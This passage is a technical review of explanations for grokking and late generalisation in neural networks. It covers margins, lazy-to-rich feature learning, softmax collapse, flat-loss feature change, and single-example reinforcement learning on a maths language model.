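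Margin growth without weight decay is far too slow to explain the division run. Lyu and colleagues repeated their addition experiment without weight decay, dividing the step size by the loss to speed up training. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as the training time (the sum of the step sizes) went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. Power and colleagues' division network needed a million steps. The linear theorems show that Adam can raise margins much faster than gradient descent, but they do not cover a transformer.

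### New features without a margin

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain grokking by a change in the network's features. "Lazy" training fits the data with the network's initial features, while "rich" training changes them. Kumar and colleagues reproduced grokking on modular arithmetic with the squared loss and no weight decay, while the norm of the weights grew. A shrinking weight norm therefore cannot be the general explanation.

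The simplest example is a regression problem, with no classes and therefore no margins. The target is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network's initial features are mostly linear, so they match this target badly. With D input features, a method with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to D², while a network that learns features can learn the target from a number proportional to D. When the number of examples is between these two, the network first drives the training loss down using its original features and does badly on new inputs. Further training on the small remaining loss then turns the network's units towards the hidden direction, and the test loss falls.

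Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay in grokking by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features change late. With a small constant, training and test loss fall together. Adjusting the constant also removed grokking from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

Explanations based on margins and on features can both be right about the same run, since the margin of the whole network usually can't grow much without new features. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the rich one that weight decay triggers or speeds up. The regression example shows only that a large late gain does not require a margin. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes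 that the length of the weights often changes along with grokking, but its causal role remains unclear.

### When rounding stops the training

Some networks never grok without weight decay, and the reason can be rounding error. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) show in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that, when cross-entropy is computed, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its score is far enough above the others. The loss on that example and the gradient for its correct class then become exactly zero, and useful learning stops. They call this softmax collapse.

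Growing weights cause the collapse. After the network has fitted its training set, much of each update only lengthens the weights. In the output layers, the cosine of the angle between the updates and this direction reached 0.9. Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation with two changes, both without weight decay:

1. They replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows in a straight line for positive scores, which they call StableMax. A network that had stayed at guessing level on addition modulo 113 then grokked, although its weights kept growing.
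2. They removed from each gradient the part that points along the weights. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of memorising.

The second result shows that growth in the weight norm delayed the useful change in the weights' direction. It doesn't show whether that change helped through larger margins or better features, because changing the direction affects both.

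In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) rearranged the formula so that the computer never adds the tiny number to 1, which removes the rounding fault without changing the loss. They then trained on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, varying ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Each cell gives the average test accuracy and the final margin, defined here as the correct score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. All rows use 32-bit numbers.

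| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-entropy | 100.0%, 17.9 | 99.6%, 27.4 | 99.0%, 36.8 |
| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3%, 13.0 | 96.4%, 15.1 | 96.5%, 12.7 |
| StableMax | 97.3%, 3,200 | 95.6%, 5,661 | 97.3%, 6,313 |

With the corrected loss, doubling the margin did not improve test accuracy, and StableMax produced enormous margins but slightly lower accuracy. These margins are not normalised, and accuracy near 100% leaves little room for improvement, so the table is weak evidence against the margin explanation. It gives clearer evidence of what sets the size of a raw margin. Adam's step starts to shrink once the gradient falls below ε, and weight decay then balances it. Since the gradient shrinks like exp(−margin), the margin settles near ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

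With the standard formula, the rounding can also cause sudden spikes in the training loss. While the gradients are almost zero, Adam's running estimate of their size decays. When an example's margin drops back below the rounding threshold, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by that tiny estimate and takes a huge step. In a network trained on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, one such spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while training with the corrected formula reached 85%. Barron and colleagues say that margins this large are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

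### Features that change while the loss is flat

A network can keep changing while its training loss is flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 pairs. They updated the hidden layer with a version of idealised Muon in which every step has the same length, however small the gradient. They chose which stretch of training to examine, steps 4,500 to 12,000, before starting the 20 runs they report.

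Every run classified all its training pairs correctly throughout that stretch. The training loss stayed near 1.5 and varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct sum, which was still higher than that of any of the other 30 answers.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also measured how much of the variation in the hidden features depends only on the sum of the two numbers. This share rose from about 2% to 11.5%. At intervals they fitted a separate final layer to the current features, using only the training pairs. That layer reached 90% test accuracy at step 6,500, while the network's own final layer took between 9,631 and 11,665 steps. The features were therefore good enough to classify most test pairs correctly before the network's own final layer did so.

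A flat loss means that the raw margins did not grow much overall. The normalised margin could still have grown if the weights were shrinking, which is plausible because the first layer started 24 times larger than usual and was subject to weight decay. So these runs do not refute the margin explanation, but they show that the training loss is a poor guide to whether further training will help.

The behaviour depends on the training setup. With one hidden layer, 9 of 10 runs met a stricter joint criterion for addition modulo 23, 4 of 10 modulo 31, and none modulo 47, 61 or 101. Deeper networks did better after retuning. The accompanying theorems prove that the effect can occur from specially constructed starting weights, but not that it occurs from ordinary random ones. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced the hidden-layer update in deeper networks with a normalised gradient, the networks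 still generalised, but the loss fell as they generalised.

### One maths problem, a million answers

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model already trained on a lot of mathematics. One of the paper's training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the answer is the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is closer. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of samples and 12.8 in 6%.

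Training accuracy on this problem was close to 100% before step 100. The model's average score on six sets of maths problems then rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem as the only training example, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, about half of its total gain from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same final average, 35.9%, but in that run test scores began to drop before training accuracy had levelled off.

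This method trains the model on its own answers, whereas cross-entropy training has it imitate a fixed correct text. At each step, the model writes 1,024 answers to the same problem, in groups of eight. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the key and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, GRPO, computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If seven of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

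When all eight answers are right, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing. But the model samples its answers at random, so a training accuracy near 100% still leaves some mistakes. At 99% accuracy, about 10 of the 128 groups in a step contain at least one wrong answer. At 99.9%, about one group does.

The objective also contains an entropy term, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more next words. This term has a gradient even when every answer is right and encourages the model to try new solutions. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the objective and measured the score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems on which the model scored 36.0% before training.

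| Parts of the objective used | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8% |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Reward and entropy | 75.6% |
| Reward, entropy, weight decay and a penalty for drifting from the original model | 74.8% |
| Entropy only | 63.4% |

The reward accounts for much of the gain, but the entropy term matters most after saturation. Without it, scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average over the six test sets by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied answers during training added another 0.8.

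Part of the gain has little to do with mathematics. Before this training, the model sometimes repeated a word endlessly and never stated a result. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement from some problems to the model learning to present its answers properly. Even when the answer key was set to 929725, an absurd value that the model almost never gave, the MATH500 score rose to 64.4%. The paper also reports the best checkpoint's score on each test set, so the scores look somewhat better than they would with a checkpoint chosen in advance.

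Wang and colleagues conclude that the late gains from training on a single example differ from grokking because weight decay hardly affects them. That reason is weak, since grokking also occurred without weight decay in Power and colleagues' division run and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A clearer difference is that the language model could already solve many test problems at the start, whereas a grokking network starts at the level of guessing.

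The margin theorems do not apply here because they assume a fixed set of labelled examples and a score for each class. The model instead writes its own training texts, which change as it learns, and countless different texts end in 12.8. The statistical bounds are also uninformative with one example. Their main term for a linear classifier is (R/γ)²/n. The margin γ cannot exceed the radius R, so this term is at least 1 when n = 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

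Extreme repetition eventually damaged the model's answers to the sail problem, its one training example. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million answers, its reasoning on that problem became a mixture of correct steps and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

### Taking away what still moves the weights

In both settings, the late gain needs an objective that keeps changing the model after training accuracy is perfect. When Prieto and colleagues weakened the objective by deliberately setting the gradient for the correct class to zero, the network stopped generalising, much as it does in softmax collapse. Wang and colleagues weakened it by removing the entropy term, and most of the improvement after saturation disappeared.

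Continued training can also move the weights in the wrong direction, as misgrokking shows. In modular arithmetic, the remaining loss or weight decay replaces a memorised solution with one built on new features, plausibly by moving the weights toward a larger normalised margin. In training on a single problem, the weights keep changing because the model still makes occasional mistakes and is pushed to vary its answers. This training acts on abilities the model mostly had already, so the gain depends heavily on the model. Training on the same sail problem raised the average score by 17.8 points for a larger Qwen maths model but by only 1.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.
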